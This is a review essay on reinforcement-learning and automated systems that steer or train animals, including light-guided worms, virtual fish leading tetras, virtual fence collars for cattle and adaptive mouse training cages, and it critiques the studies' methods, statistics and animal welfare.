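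Harvard MCB's *AI Agents Help Worms Find Food by Integrating with Their Nervous Systems*, the team's own summary, says that the worms could override the agent's signals if they had enough reason to. Another possible explanation is that the steering was imprecise. A worm wandering around the target could have run into food half a centimetre away, and a trial with the same target but no food would have shown how far worms usually wander. The team's reading is supported by the 270 trials with food, in which only one worm left the food after reaching it, though the agent's target was away from the food in only a third of those trials.

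For the obstacle test, Li and colleagues scattered 12 pieces of paper, each with sides of one to three millimetres, between the worm and the food. The agent had no information about the paper and no extra training. The line 1 and line 2 worms still reached the food in more than half of the trials, while worms without the agent almost never did.

Li and colleagues call this "cooperative computation", meaning that the artificial and living networks each handled part of the task. The agent supplied a direction that the worm lacked, and the worm got around obstacles that the agent could not detect. They contrast this with earlier optogenetic work that turned the worm into a passive robot. The results support the claim in this limited sense, but neither partner adapted to the other during the tests, as far as anyone measured. The agent's policy was frozen, and nobody checked whether the worms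 learned anything about the light. In the doctoral thesis *Adding to and building up very small nervous systems*, first author Li (2024) is more reserved about the hybrid as a model of a growing brain. Somebody had to choose the agent's reward in advance, whereas new neurons in an animal take on their roles without such instructions.

### Fresh worms and a frozen policy

The experiment was a good test of whether RL can find a steering policy from a small amount of data, but a poor test of whether worms change under that policy, partly because of the training data. The recordings mixed data from the worms' first minute under the light with data from their twentieth, and the 90 inputs included neither the time nor the earlier flashes, so training averaged away any change in responsiveness.

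The policy also used much more light than the training recordings did. Line 1 worms were lit 46% of the time in the tests, compared with 10% in the recordings, where two lit seconds in a row occurred only about 1% of the time. Performative prediction concerns this kind of gap. Whatever the extra light did to the worms, it didn't stop the steering from working within 10 minutes.

The main measure of success was how close the worm ever got to the target. A worm that reached the target in the third minute and stopped responding in the fifth would have had a perfect score. The food trials likewise counted only whether the worm arrived. Comparing how worms moved after flashes in the first and last minutes would be more informative, and this is still possible because Li and colleagues have published the processed tracks. The trials could not reveal slower changes because each one used a new worm.

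The agent helped the worms find food in an arena where they would otherwise have wandered. The light may harm the worms. For line 4, Li and colleagues limited it to one-second pulses with four-second rests because they were concerned about phototoxicity, but they did not report on the worms' health afterwards. Harvard MCB suggests that similar algorithms could tailor deep brain stimulation to individual people with Parkinson's disease. Such a patient might live with the stimulator for years, and a 10-minute test on a fresh worm is little evidence of how the method would work over that time.

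### Virtual fish that lead live tetras

In *Controlling Fish Schools via Reinforcement Learning of Virtual Fish Movement*, Nishii and Kawashima (2026) used images of fish as a gentler control. They put a screen behind a narrow tank and showed three live rummy-nose tetras four virtual fish that moved as a unit. They chose images of fish over predators or food because predators would have caused stress, and constant feeding could have harmed the tetras' health and fouled the water. The work is a 2018 Kyoto University bachelor's thesis, which they translated into English in 2026.

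The agent tried to move the live school toward the left or right end of the tank, and the target end switched from time to time. Once a second, it observed which of 10 cells across the tank's width held the centre of the school and which held the virtual fish, then moved the virtual fish by up to two cells either way. The reward ranged from −1 when the school was at the opposite end to +1 when it was at the target end.

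The learning method was Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values Q(s, a), one for each state s and action a. After an action brings a reward r and a new state s′, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent has just learned about the action's value and its previous estimate, and α (0.1 in the live experiment) sets how far the entry moves.

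Nishii and Kawashima first tested this on a simulated school. When the virtual fish were within 30% of the tank's width of the school, it ignored them with a fixed probability p and otherwise swam toward them. With p at 0, 0.3 or 0.6, the agent eventually did about as well as a near-optimal rule written by hand. With p at 0.9, it reached about 70% of that rule's reward after ten million steps. Because p was fixed, the school was as likely to follow the virtual fish after a thousand exposures as on the first. To represent habituation, p would have to rise with exposure and fall with rest.

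The agent started with the values it had learned in simulation at p = 0.6 and then trained on the live tetras for 1,800 steps, or 30 minutes. Its table had 500 entries, so if the steps had been spread evenly, each entry would have been updated only three or four times and kept about two thirds of its starting value. Nishii and Kawashima did not test the policy from the simulation on its own, so it isn't clear how much the agent learned from the live fish.

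They then ran the learned policy for 900 seconds on the same three fish. They compared it with a simple rule, in which the virtual fish went to the target end and stayed there, and with a blank screen. Positions run from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right.

| Condition | Mean position, target left | Mean position, target right | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned policy | 0.358 | 0.525 | 0.166 |
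| Simple rule | 0.461 | 0.562 | 0.101 |
| No virtual fish | 0.501 | 0.495 | −0.006 |

In a tank 30 cm wide, the learned policy shifted the school by about 5 cm and the simple rule by about 3 cm.

### One school, 900 seconds

Nishii and Kawashima report a p-value of about 10⁻⁵¹ for the learned policy, which greatly overstates the evidence. Their test treated each second as an independent sample, but a school that is on the left now will probably still be there a second later. If the correlation between successive seconds were 0.9, 900 seconds would contain about as much information as 47 independent observations. With that rough correction, the learned policy's effect would still be clear, but the simple rule's would no longer be significant at the 5% level. Even with a correction, a sample of three fish in one tank is too small to represent tetras in general. The tests also compared left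 with right within each condition and did not compare the learned policy with the simple rule.

Nishii and Kawashima also tested the learned policy before the comparison conditions. If the tetras were gradually losing interest in the images, the simple rule would have looked worse because it came later. The researchers expected the virtual fish's earlier movements to influence the live fish, so they left at least 10 minutes of rest between sessions, but they did not check whether that was enough. In the mice that watched a disk sweep overhead, nine minutes of exposure still had an effect a week later. Running the conditions in a different order on several schools would have separated the policy's effect from the effect of what the fish had already seen.

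Shibayama and Kawashima (2026), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Closed-loop Guidance of Fish Schools*, describe another weakness in the earlier work. Tetras explore, so they sometimes swim to the target end by themselves, and the old reward paid the agent for this. With unlimited data it would matter little, since the wandering would average out across actions. In half an hour of live training it could easily mislead. Their new reward is

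r = β · r_school + (1 − β) · r_direction,

where the first term pays the virtual fish for staying near the live ones and the second for being near the target end. This encourages the agent to stay with the school and lead it. However, the agent can still earn more by luck, because virtual fish that wait at the target end score higher whenever the school happens to wander over.

Shibayama and Kawashima trained the new policy entirely in simulation, for about a million steps, and froze it before using it on live fish. They say that this much training on live animals would take too long and raise welfare concerns. The simulated school again ignored the agent with a fixed probability. The policy guided live schools of three, five and eight tetras, but its influence was weaker with eight than with five, and adding more independently controlled virtual fish did not help. Because the policy was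 frozen, the agent's learning can't explain any weakening of guidance during a session.

### A robot guppy and the fifteenth minute

Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, tested four models of fish behaviour using a 3D-printed guppy magnetically coupled to a wheeled robot under the tank. For each model, they trained a policy in simulation to lead a fish from place to place, and then ran the policy with live female guppies in 18 trials of 15 minutes. A model that describes guppies well should produce a policy that does about as well with live fish as it did in simulation.

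Hocke and colleagues compared four models of how guppies respond to a leader. In the simplest, the fish always follows. Two others used rules about distance and alignment, and the fourth was a neural network trained on recorded guppy tracks. The gap between simulated and live results in goals per trial, measured by the earth mover's distance, was 51.3 for the always-following fish, 34.9 and 29.9 for the rule-based models, and 7.8 for the neural network. However, a better model of the fish did not clearly produce a faster leader. With live guppies, the policy from one rule-based model averaged 36 seconds per goal and the policy from the neural network averaged 61, but both varied very widely.

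This study did measure change within a session, and found that the number of goals reached per minute fell by 2.6% each minute. Hocke and colleagues call the decline small, but it compounds to about 31% fewer goals in the fifteenth minute than in the first. In simulation the rate rose slightly, since the simulated fish could not tire or lose interest. The researchers had limited trials to 15 minutes because guppies usually interact less toward the end of longer sessions. The limit makes sense for comparing models, but it excludes the period in which a guppy changes most.

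Hocke and colleagues say that the decline is consistent with fatigue. It is also consistent with habituation, and the trials can't distinguish the two. Showing the guppy something new near the end could do so, because a habituated fish might then respond to the robot again, while a tired one probably wouldn't. The live guppies also differed from each other much more than the simulated ones did. Some followed the robot closely and others kept their distance, so the average decline may combine fish that never lost interest with fish that soon did.

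Insects can habituate to direct stimulation as well. In *Toward generic control for soft robotic systems*, Sun, Deng and colleagues (2025) steered a live cockroach with a controller that they also used on a soft robotic arm and a robotic fish. The controller learns a rough model of how the body moves and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. Continuous stimulation failed because the cockroach habituated, and stimulating it only when necessary slowed the habituation. An agent rewarded only for progress toward a target has no incentive to stimulate sparingly unless its training sessions are long enough for habituation to reduce the reward.

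### Animals that learn the rule

An animal can also learn what the agent tends to do. Shibayama and Kawashima cite a study by Bierbach and co-authors titled *Live Fish Learn to Anticipate the Movement of a Fish-like Robot*. A fish that anticipates its leader may follow a familiar route more easily but be harder to lead along a new one.

In *Real-time closed-loop feedback system for mouse mesoscale cortical signal and movement control*, mice received live feedback on their own brain activity and learned to change it according to a fixed rule. Their performance was above 70% by the tenth session. It dropped sharply when the researchers changed the rule on day 11, but the mice then learned the new one.

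Retraining an agent may look like such a rule change to an animal that has adapted to the old policy. If so, a brief trial would underestimate how well the new policy works, because the animal would not yet have adapted to it. The worm and tetra experiments avoided this problem by using fresh animals or short sessions, but it would recur with cattle that wear a collar for months or laboratory animals that train every day.

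### Living tissue that drifts while the agent learns

The closest thing to a long test is *Controlling Biological Neural Networks with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wülfing, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), which used cultures of about 250,000 rat neurons grown on arrays of 60 electrodes. These networks fire in spontaneous bursts, and an electric pulse evokes a stronger response the longer it comes after the last burst, up to a limit. The agent chose when and where to stimulate, and it received a higher reward the closer the number of evoked spikes was to a target.

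The relation between delay and response drifted over tens of minutes, so a fixed rule fitted at the start would have become inaccurate. The agent coped partly through its inputs, which included the strengths of the last two evoked responses and the last two spontaneous bursts and gave it clues to the tissue's current state. It also kept learning throughout, using only its latest 300 samples so that it would forget experience that no longer applied. Those samples covered roughly 50 to 90 minutes, given about 3,500 trials in 10 to 17 hours.

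Wülfing and colleagues analysed 29 cultures. In 27, responses were closer to the target after learning than under random stimulation; in the other two, the control became unstable. A journal version followed in 2019. According to Bernstein Center Freiburg's *Controlling Biological Neuronal Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, the learned controllers in those 27 cultures also beat a linear controller by a large margin. The approach grew out of *Autonomous Optimization of Targeted Stimulation of Neuronal Networks* (2016), in which Kumar, Wülfing and colleagues argued that fixed stimulation does not account for the tissue's own ongoing activity.

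In one culture that the 2018 paper shows in detail, the responses stayed near the target for hours while the agent's policy changed. The agent shifted towards shorter delays, and after about 3,000 trials it favoured a different electrode. Someone looking only at the responses would have concluded that the tissue hadn't changed. When an agent adapts well, the log of its actions can be better evidence of change in the subject than the outcome it holds steady. The log isn't conclusive, though, because an agent that keeps learning may change its policy even when the subject stays the same.

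Wülfing and colleagues write that the origin of the drift is unclear. The strength of the spontaneous bursts also drifted, which suggests a background process, but stimulation might also have changed the connections between neurons. Cultures left unstimulated for the same number of hours would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The random stimulation always came before the learned policy, so comparing the two mixes the effect of learning with the effect of time. All 29 cultures had a recording site that stayed active throughout, so the sample excluded the cultures that changed most drastically.

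An agent may not need to relearn its whole policy to follow such changes. Pagadala (2026), in *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain*, simulated 64 neurons whose sensitivity to light varied between simulations and was hidden from the controller. A fixed neural-network controller did badly when the sensitivity was high, and training it for longer improved its predictions but worsened its control. For a simpler linear controller, re-estimating a single number, the strength of the response to light, gave 87% of the benefit of continually re-estimating the whole model, though this fell to 24% when the neurons were noisier. Giving the neural network the same estimate also removed most of its problem.

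A worm-steering agent could keep a similar estimate by comparing each flash's expected effect with what the worm did next. However, the sensitivity of Pagadala's simulated neurons was fixed within each nine-second run and unaffected by stimulation. In an animal that habituates, each flash used to measure the response may also weaken it.

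## Virtual fences that train cattle

A virtual fence keeps cattle in part of a field without posts or wire, using collars that play a warning tone and then give an electric pulse. Unlike the worm and fish experiments, it acts on the same animals for weeks or months. It works only once they have learned what the tone means. A cow new to the collar will walk straight across the boundary because she can't see it.

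### How the collar works

The farmer draws a boundary in a phone app, which sends it to a collar on each animal. The collar finds its position by satellite and checks it more often near the line. Fuchs, Stachowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Stress indicators in dairy cows adapting to virtual fencing*, used collars from the Norwegian company Nofence that recorded positions four times a second within 3.5 metres of the line. At about that distance, the collar starts a tone that rises in pitch. If the cow turns back, the tone stops. If she crosses the line, the collar gives her neck a one-second pulse. If she ignores three rounds of tone and pulse, the collar reports an escape to the farmer and stops both until she returns.

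Most commercial collars appear to follow fixed rules like these. *Biologically informed algorithms for modeling cattle response to auditory cues* (James, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes many current systems as running on fixed thresholds. Nofence's collars have one rule that depends on the animal's record, which Perea, Macon and colleagues (2026) describe in *Differential response of Angus-Hereford and Rarámuri Criollo cattle*. A new collar starts in a teaching mode, in which the tone ends as soon as the cow stops or turns slightly. The collar counts these successes and, after 20, switches to a standard mode, in which stopping or turning slightly no longer ends the tone and the cow must retreat about two metres.

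### Why the tone has to predict the pulse

A gas cannon loses its effect on geese because nothing follows the bang. The collar's tone is also harmless, but a pulse follows if the cow walks on. According to the University of Arizona Cooperative Extension's training guide, cattle learn to turn away at the tone alone, so they can control whether they receive a pulse. This works only if the tone reliably comes before the pulse and turning back prevents it. Fuchs and colleagues cite earlier work in which animals that received pulses without a warning seemed confused and helpless, or came to fear a place instead of a sound.

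Successful training produces misleading data. A log from well-trained cows contains many tones, hardly any pulses and almost no crossings. An agent that learned from this log could learn that pulses are unnecessary and stop giving them. The cows' response to the tone would then probably weaken, because it depended on the pulses.

### Learning alone and in a group

Colusso, Clark and Lomax (2020), in *Should Dairy Cattle Be Trained to a Virtual Fence System*, tested 23 Holstein-Friesian cows near Sydney. They put lucerne cubes at the far end of a 100-metre paddock and set a virtual fence 70 metres in front of the feed. Each cow had four 10-minute tests, either alone or in a group of five or six. For two more tests, the cows trained alone were put in groups and those trained in groups were tested alone.

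The estimated chance that a cow reached the feed after meeting the fence fell from 82% in the first four tests to 26% in the last two. The share of tones followed by a pulse fell from 45% to 14%. The crossings are the stronger evidence because observers recorded them directly, while the collars produced only 51 of a possible 138 complete records.

After the swap, cows trained in groups and tested alone had an 88% chance of triggering their collars, compared with 36% for cows trained alone and tested in groups. Colusso and colleagues suggest that the group-trained cows had relied on their herd mates' reactions and learned less about the tone themselves. But only the cows trained alone had company in the final tests. In a group of trained cows, the first to hear a tone may turn and take the others with her, so the lower figure could reflect being in a group rather than better learning. Testing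 both sets alone would have separated these explanations.

The experiment ended after six tests because the cows no longer walked toward the feed. Colusso and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rotating among three paddocks and letting the cows eat there every morning with the collars off. They think the cows still learned where the fence was in each paddock.

### Eight weeks in four paddocks

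Fuchs and colleagues followed Swiss dairy cows for 59 days. Two groups of five grazed behind a virtual fence and two behind an electric wire, and all moved to a new paddock three times. Two cows dropped out because of illness, leaving eight virtually fenced cows and ten controls in the analysis.

The eight cows received 860 tones and 55 pulses, and no cow escaped. They received 18 of the pulses on the first day and 64% in the first three half-days. The ratio of pulses to tones was 0.22 in the first week, 0.02 in the fourth, 0.01 in the sixth and zero in the eighth. Moving to the second paddock brought more tones and a few more pulses, but fewer than at the start, so the cows had learned something about the tone and not just the location of one line. (The paper reports that a cow needed an average of 7.9 pairs of tone and pulse before she responded to the tone alone. This is hard to reconcile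 with 55 pulses among eight cows, or about seven each.)

These cows had little reason to cross. The fence closed off only a strip 10 to 15 metres wide, and they had as much feed as they wanted in the barn for the other half of each day.

Perea and colleagues made crossing more tempting by putting hay at both ends of each pen. They tested 30 Angus-Hereford cows and 30 Rarámuri Criollo cows, a Mexican heritage breed. The fence closed off the west end for three days, then the east end for three days, and was then off for three days before the sequence repeated. Overall, the cows were inside the permitted zone 97% of the time. The zone covered about three quarters of each pen, so cows that ignored the fence and spread out evenly would have been inside it about 75% of the time.

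The Angus-Hereford cows received more tones and pulses than the Criollo cows on the first day with the fence on, and more pulses per tone throughout. The study had only three pens per breed, so differences between the groups in each pen, rather than between breeds, could account for part of this. Individual cows also varied widely. One Angus-Hereford cow received 34 tones and 15 pulses on that first day, while one Criollo received none in the whole study. Activity may explain some of this variation, since the more active cows in *Training Rarámuri Criollo Cattle to Virtual Fencing in a Chaparral Rangeland* typically met the fence more often early on.

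### What a falling pulse count can mean

Most studies treat a fall in pulses as evidence of learning, but it has other possible causes.

| Why pulses fall | Tones | Where the animals are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They turn back at the tone | Continue | About as near the line as animals behind a wire |
| They avoid the area | Fall as well | Far from the line, with pasture left ungrazed |
| They follow trained herd mates | Few for the followers | With the herd |
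| The collar can't deliver a pulse | May continue | Possibly beyond the line |
| They ignore three pulses and the collar stops | Stop | Beyond the line |

Fuchs and colleagues have good evidence for the first explanation. The cows triggered about as many tones in weeks four to eight as in the first week, so they were still approaching the line. They also kept the same average distance from the closed strip as the cows behind wire, at 42% of the maximum.

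Animals in other studies also seem to have avoided the fence. Fuchs and colleagues cite a 2021 trial in which dairy cows used about 25% less pasture per day behind a virtual fence than behind an electric one. They also cite a study in which the sheep that received the most pulses per contact stopped approaching the boundary. The fence contained those sheep, but they hadn't learned to use the tone. A farmer who looked only at the pulse count would have thought they were trained.

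*Assessing learning, behaviour, and stress level in goats* (Wilms, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a collar's log can be wrong. Two groups of ten goats in Austria each spent 12 days behind a virtual fence and 12 behind a physical one. The smallest goats sometimes did not react when their collars logged a pulse, probably because the electrodes made poor contact with their thin necks. One goat crossed the virtual fence line and did not react to three logged pulses.

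Wilms and colleagues measured learning by a success ratio, the share of tones not followed by a pulse. It rose from 0.62 on the first two days to 0.91 on days eight and nine, then fell to 0.78. But on day nine of the first period, all ten goats crossed the line and stayed on the other side for several minutes while their collars played tones, and only one received a pulse. Wilms and colleagues suspect a weak satellite or phone signal. The formula counted the other goats' tones as successes, so the breakout helped raise the ratio for days eight and nine, when it was highest.

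Days without any tones are also a problem for this ratio. In 46 cases, a goat triggered no tone all day. Earlier studies had scored such days as perfect, but Wilms and colleagues left them out. They found that counting them as successes or as failures made little difference, though this might not hold for a herd that had started to avoid the boundary.

Perea and colleagues had three collars fail among 60 cows in 18 days. One could no longer give pulses, and the other two lost their phone connection. The researchers quickly replaced the collars and excluded the incomplete data. A farmer with several hundred animals on open range might take longer to notice that a cow with no recorded pulses had a broken collar.

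### Feed, calves and moving lines

How cattle respond to a virtual fence depends partly on what lies beyond it. In Colusso and colleagues' tests, the collars recorded 238 tones and 88 pulses delivered to cows that had already reached the lucerne and were eating it. The researchers left these signals out of their learning figures because they did not reflect a response to the boundary, but the records show that some cows kept eating despite the pulses. *The Effects of Dairy Heifer Age at Training on Rate of Learning* (Verdon and Rawnsley, 2020) describes an earlier trial in which, by the fourth session, young cows either consistently avoided the fence or consistently tolerated the pulses to reach the feed. In that trial, six-month-old animals received a smaller proportion of pulses after the researchers gave them fresh silage. Hungry animals can therefore appear to be slow learners, and feeding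 them may work better than giving them more pulses.

Herd mates can make a virtual fence more or less effective. Colusso and colleagues cite a case in which one animal's reaction to a pulse turned a whole herd away from a riverbank. In the Austrian breakout, only one goat received a pulse. It ran back, and the others followed slowly, stopping to graze on the way. Young animals are a common problem because they often wear no collar. The goats' kids ran ahead across the line, and the next day a mother followed them. Wilms and colleagues cite a trial in which a virtual fence was half as effective at containing cows with calves as cows without them.

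A main attraction of virtual fences is that a farmer can offer fresh grass without moving posts. The Swiss cows and those studied by Perea and colleagues coped with boundary changes every few days or weeks. Faster changes could make the tone less useful to an animal, because a step that was safe an hour ago may now bring a pulse. James and colleagues report that a review for the Australian government advised against rapidly moving boundaries.

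### Memory between seasons

Many herds spend the winter indoors or move between farms, so cattle may go months without a virtual fence. Verdon and Rawnsley tested how long training lasts, using 59 heifers (cows that have not yet calved) and collars that a researcher operated by hand. One group first trained at 22 months old. Three others first trained at 6, 9 or 12 months and again at 22 months.

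The heifers that started at 22 months needed fewer encounters to learn to respond to the tone alone than those that started at 9 or 12 months. The older heifers were also seven months pregnant, so age may not fully explain the difference.

All three early groups received a smaller proportion of pulses in their second training than in their first, but they did no better than heifers of the same age that had never trained, so the improvement probably came from being older rather than from memory. The group that first trained at nine months needed the most encounters the second time. Verdon and Rawnsley recommend retraining after a long break. The shortest break they tested was about ten months, so the study doesn't show whether cattle would remember the training after a four-month winter. Hall Hansson (2026) also calls long-term memory uncertain in *Virtual fencing in cattle production*, a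 master's thesis reviewing the research.

### A model of learning and habituation

James and colleagues combined cue strength, learning, habituation and social influence in one model. Simplified slightly, the chance that a cow turns back at a tone is

P(turn) = 1 / (1 + exp[−g · k · (S · F · L − θ)]).

S rises from 0 to 1 with the loudness of the tone, and F is highest at the pitch cattle respond to most. L is learning, which follows an S-shaped curve, L = 1 / (1 + exp[−γ(t − t₅₀)]), where t is time or the number of exposures. θ is the threshold at which turning becomes more likely than not, k sets how sharp the threshold is, and g is the influence of nearby cows.

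The paper's simulations use γ = 0.1 and t₅₀ = 25, and one of them uses a threshold of θ = 0.3. With a strong tone (S · F = 0.8), a cow passes the threshold at about t = 20. With a weaker tone (S · F = 0.4), she passes it at about t = 36. If wind or distance keeps S · F below 0.3, she never passes it, however much she learns.

Habituation follows H = exp(−λt), with λ = 0.05. It reduces how strongly a cow moves in response to a sound, but it does not appear in the equation for turning. If H multiplied the other terms in that equation, the strong tone would peak at about 0.11, far below the threshold, and the fence would never work. James and colleagues describe habituation as a response to tones that have no consequences, but H depends only on t, not on whether pulses follow. One of their simulations turns the pulses off after training and relies on tones. Learning can't fade in this model,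 so the simulation can't show whether real cows would start to ignore the tone.

Because g multiplies the whole difference from the threshold, the social term makes a trained cow more likely to turn when its neighbours turn, but an untrained cow less likely. This is inconsistent with the behaviour of the untrained goats and cows that followed their herd mates.

James and colleagues fitted the model to published results, taking their parameter ranges from 20 studies. They then compared it with 19 outcomes from 10 papers and reported an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weak evidence that the model predicts well, because they had adjusted the parameters separately for each study until the model matched that study's results. The comparison also mixes percentages, hours and ratios, so a few large numbers can dominate R². They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the predictions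 on live cattle.

The simulations include an adaptive collar system that targets 1 to 6.5 pulses per cow per day during training and 0.06 to 0.12 afterwards. When the rate is too high, the program makes a tone less likely to lead to a pulse, and when the rate is too low, more likely. The fall in pulses after training is therefore partly due to the program's targets. On a real farm, such a rule would also penalise good learning. If the herd received almost no pulses, the program would raise the risk of a pulse for any cow that approached the line, and she could not predict this from her own behaviour. Adapting the tone without changing what happens when a cow turns back would avoid this problem.

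### Stress and welfare

The most obvious concern is the pulse. Fuchs and colleagues give its energy as 0.2 joules over a second, compared with up to 5 joules in under a hundredth of a second from a typical European electric fence. But energy is only a rough guide to pain, and a cow can't walk away from her collar as she can from a wire. In Verdon and Rawnsley's study, the most common response to a pulse was to run forward, and in 13% of responses the animal bucked while running. *Influence of virtual fence on heart rate response* (2025) cites an earlier measurement on a single cow, whose heart rate rose to 94 beats per minute during a pulse and took about 13 minutes to return to her average of 56.

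The evidence on lasting stress is more reassuring. In a Swiss study, Fuchs and colleagues found no significant difference between virtually and electrically fenced cows in milk yield, body weight, feed intake, lying time or the stress hormone cortisol in milk. Hall Hansson's review likewise finds no consistent harm compared with electric fencing. But the Swiss study had only eight cows behind the virtual fence, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Cortisol in milk reflects roughly the previous two to four hours, and the cows grazed for about nine to eleven hours before milking, so the milk samples might not have shown a brief reaction early in a session.

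Some behaviour did differ between the groups. In the first paddock, the virtually fenced cows pushed each other away more often than the controls. They had also done so somewhat more before the fence was on, although that difference could be chance. The Austrian goats stood alert in 4.3% of observations behind the virtual fence and 3.2% behind the physical one. Wilms and colleagues suggest insecurity or fear as the reason, but kids could wander past the virtual fence and not the physical one, which may have made their mothers more watchful. The goats' cortisol levels don't clearly show whether either fence was more stressful, because whenever the two groups differed, the same group had the higher level, whichever fence it was behind.

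Nearly all of these comparisons are with electric fencing, which also relies on shocks. They can help a farmer decide whether to replace a wire with a collar, but they don't show whether cattle would be better off behind a barrier that gives no shocks, such as a hedge. Collars save the farmer the work of moving fences and can keep cattle out of sensitive areas. They are hardest on a cow in her first few days of wearing one, and may be hard on her again each year if she forgets her training over the winter.

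## Automated feeding and training of animals

Virtual fence collars train every cow to do one thing, using nearly the same rules for each. Neuroscientists need mice and rats to learn much harder tasks, such as comparing two sounds separated by a pause, and the training often takes weeks or months. A few laboratories have therefore built agents that model how an animal learns and use the model to choose its next lesson. These agents are designed to change the animal they act on. Automated feeders on farms also act on the same animals for months, but they mostly treat appetite as a fixed signal, even though the animals learn from the feeder too.

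### Choosing the next trial

Bak, Choi and colleagues (2016) proposed the basic method in *Adaptive optimal training of animal behavior*. In their task, a rat receives two stimuli, x₁ and x₂, and should go left if the first was stronger and right if the second was. They model its choice as

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + hc)]).

Here b is a bias toward one side, and a₁ and a₂ are the rat's sensitivities to the stimuli. The variable c is +1 or −1 depending on which side was correct last time, and h is the rat's tendency to choose that side. Training should bring b and h to zero and make the choice depend on the difference between x₁ and x₂.

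The method also needs a model of learning. Bak and colleagues assume that the rat changes its weights w = (b, a₁, a₂, h) in the direction that raises its expected reward:

Δw = α · f · P(right) · P(left) · g.

α is the learning rate, f is +1 if right was correct and −1 if left was, and g is the list of inputs (1, x₁, x₂, c). The product P(right) · P(left) is largest when the rat is undecided, so the rule predicts that it learns most from strong stimuli that it can't yet classify. The agent then chooses the stimulus with the highest value of (w_goal − w) · Δw, which measures the expected progress toward the goal.

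In a simpler case, there is one stimulus, −1 for left and +1 for right. A rat with a bias of 1 and no sensitivity goes right 73% of the time, whatever the stimulus. The goal is a bias of 0 and a sensitivity of 4. Either kind of trial raises the sensitivity by 0.197α, but a right trial also raises the bias by the same amount, while a left trial lowers it by that much. The right trial scores 0.59α and the left trial 0.98α, so the agent presents a left trial, which the rat has only a 27% chance of answering correctly.

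Bak and colleagues fitted the learning rule to records of a real rat in training and estimated that learning had a larger effect on its behaviour than random drift. But they tested the agent's choice of trials only on simulated learners that followed the assumed rule, with or without random noise. The agent's choices trained these learners much faster than random stimuli did, though the learners earned fewer rewards during training. Bak and colleagues warned that a live animal might lose motivation if it failed so often, and that the method could do badly if the model of the animal was wrong.

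### Live mice in automated cages

In *Novel and optimized mouse behavior enabled by fully autonomous HABITS*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method on live mice, apparently for the first time. HABITS is a home cage with lights, buzzers and three spouts. A mouse lives in it for up to three months and gets all its water by doing trials whenever it likes, without anyone handling it. After each trial, the agent updates a model of the mouse's choices and selects the trial that should bring the model closest to the goal.

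| Task | Mice | Result with the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare two click rates | 7 with the agent, 8 with random trials | All 7 learned, against 5 of 8, and in fewer trials |
| Tell a high tone from a low one | 10 with the agent, 10 with an anti-bias rule, 10 with random trials | No faster, but less bias toward one side |
| Follow a sound's direction, then its pitch, then the reverse rule for pitch | 10 with the agent, 8 with random trials | Faster when switching to pitch, but not in the other two stages |

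In the click task, the difference between seven of seven and five of eight could easily be chance. The difference in the number of trials is better evidence (p < 0.01). The agent began mostly with easy comparisons and then made them harder, so its mice got more trials right throughout than the mice given random trials. In the 2016 simulation, by contrast, the success rate was low. One reason for the difference may be that Yu and colleagues' formula penalises trials that the mouse will probably get wrong.

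The agent seems to help mainly by correcting bad habits. In Yu and colleagues' simulations, it had no advantage when the learner was free of noise such as side bias and reliance on earlier trials. The mice may lose their biases, or the agent may only compensate for them. In the tone task, the agent kept presenting trials against each mouse's preferred side even after the mouse had become an expert. But in the task with three rules, Yu and colleagues later gave both groups the same random trials, and the mice trained by the agent were still less biased. Studies of other agents could use the same check to measure how much of the subject's change remains when the agent stops adapting to it.

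### Why animals need shaping

Shaping means teaching a complex behaviour through simpler steps. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) offers a mathematical theory of why it works. The learner in this theory is a simple neural network that makes T choices, each between two options, and learns only if all T are correct. At first it guesses, so with T = 8 it succeeds about once in 256 attempts. The time it needs to learn one part of a task grows roughly exponentially with T.

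The full task combines several parts, such as attending to a sound's pitch and to its direction. With two parts, direct training takes about

1 / (m₁² + m₂²)

times as long as learning one part alone. Each m is the attention that the learner first gives to a part multiplied by that part's true importance. If both parts matter equally and the learner attends to them equally, each m is 1/2. Direct training then takes twice as long as one part, so teaching the parts separately saves no time. But if the learner attends almost entirely to the part that matters least, each m could be 1/8, and direct training would take 32 times as long. Teaching the parts first would take two such periods plus a shorter one to combine them.

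Lee and colleagues also found that learning the parts first made the learner more robust to noise, unless the noise in learning the parts was large, in which case both methods failed. Their theory assumes that the parts are independent, and they did not test it on animals. But it suggests that shaping should matter most when an animal's natural attention is far from what the task requires.

Shaping can also fail if the steps are too large. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* (Tong, Murthy and Reddy, 2025) simulated students learning a sequence of actions from a teacher that was given only their successes and failures. A simple teacher added a step whenever the student's success rate passed a threshold, a rule similar to the one Nofence's cattle collars use to leave their teaching mode. This teacher failed abruptly when an untrained student had less than about a 15% chance of getting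 each new step right. After each new step was added, the student went unrewarded for so long that it unlearned the earlier ones.

Tong and colleagues designed a better teacher with three rules:

- Make the task harder when the success rate is high.
- Keep it the same while the student is still improving.
- Make it easier when performance starts to fall.

This teacher moved back and forth between levels and did about as well as a planning algorithm that needs much more computation. The 15% limit depends on the simulated learning rule, so it may be quite different for a mouse. But the third rule needs no model of the animal, so it is a useful safeguard when the model may be wrong.

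### Rewards without learning

Mice often start a new task by licking only one spout, which earns a reward on about half the trials even if they ignore the sound. Trainers use anti-bias rules to prevent this, but an animal can learn the pattern that a fixed rule creates. Under Yu and colleagues' standard rule, if the reward has been on the same side for three trials in a row, it usually switches sides on the next. If the sides were otherwise random, a mouse that learned only this pattern would be right 57% of the time. That is below the 75% required to count as learning the task, but the mouse would still be rewarded for following the pattern without listening to the sound. Bak and colleagues had warned that fixed rules against side bias could make an animal rely more on past trials.

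The rewards an animal earns are also a poor guide to how quickly it is learning. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which rats that responded slowly at the start earned less per unit of time but learned faster. An agent that judged its lessons by each day's rewards could therefore encourage hasty responses.

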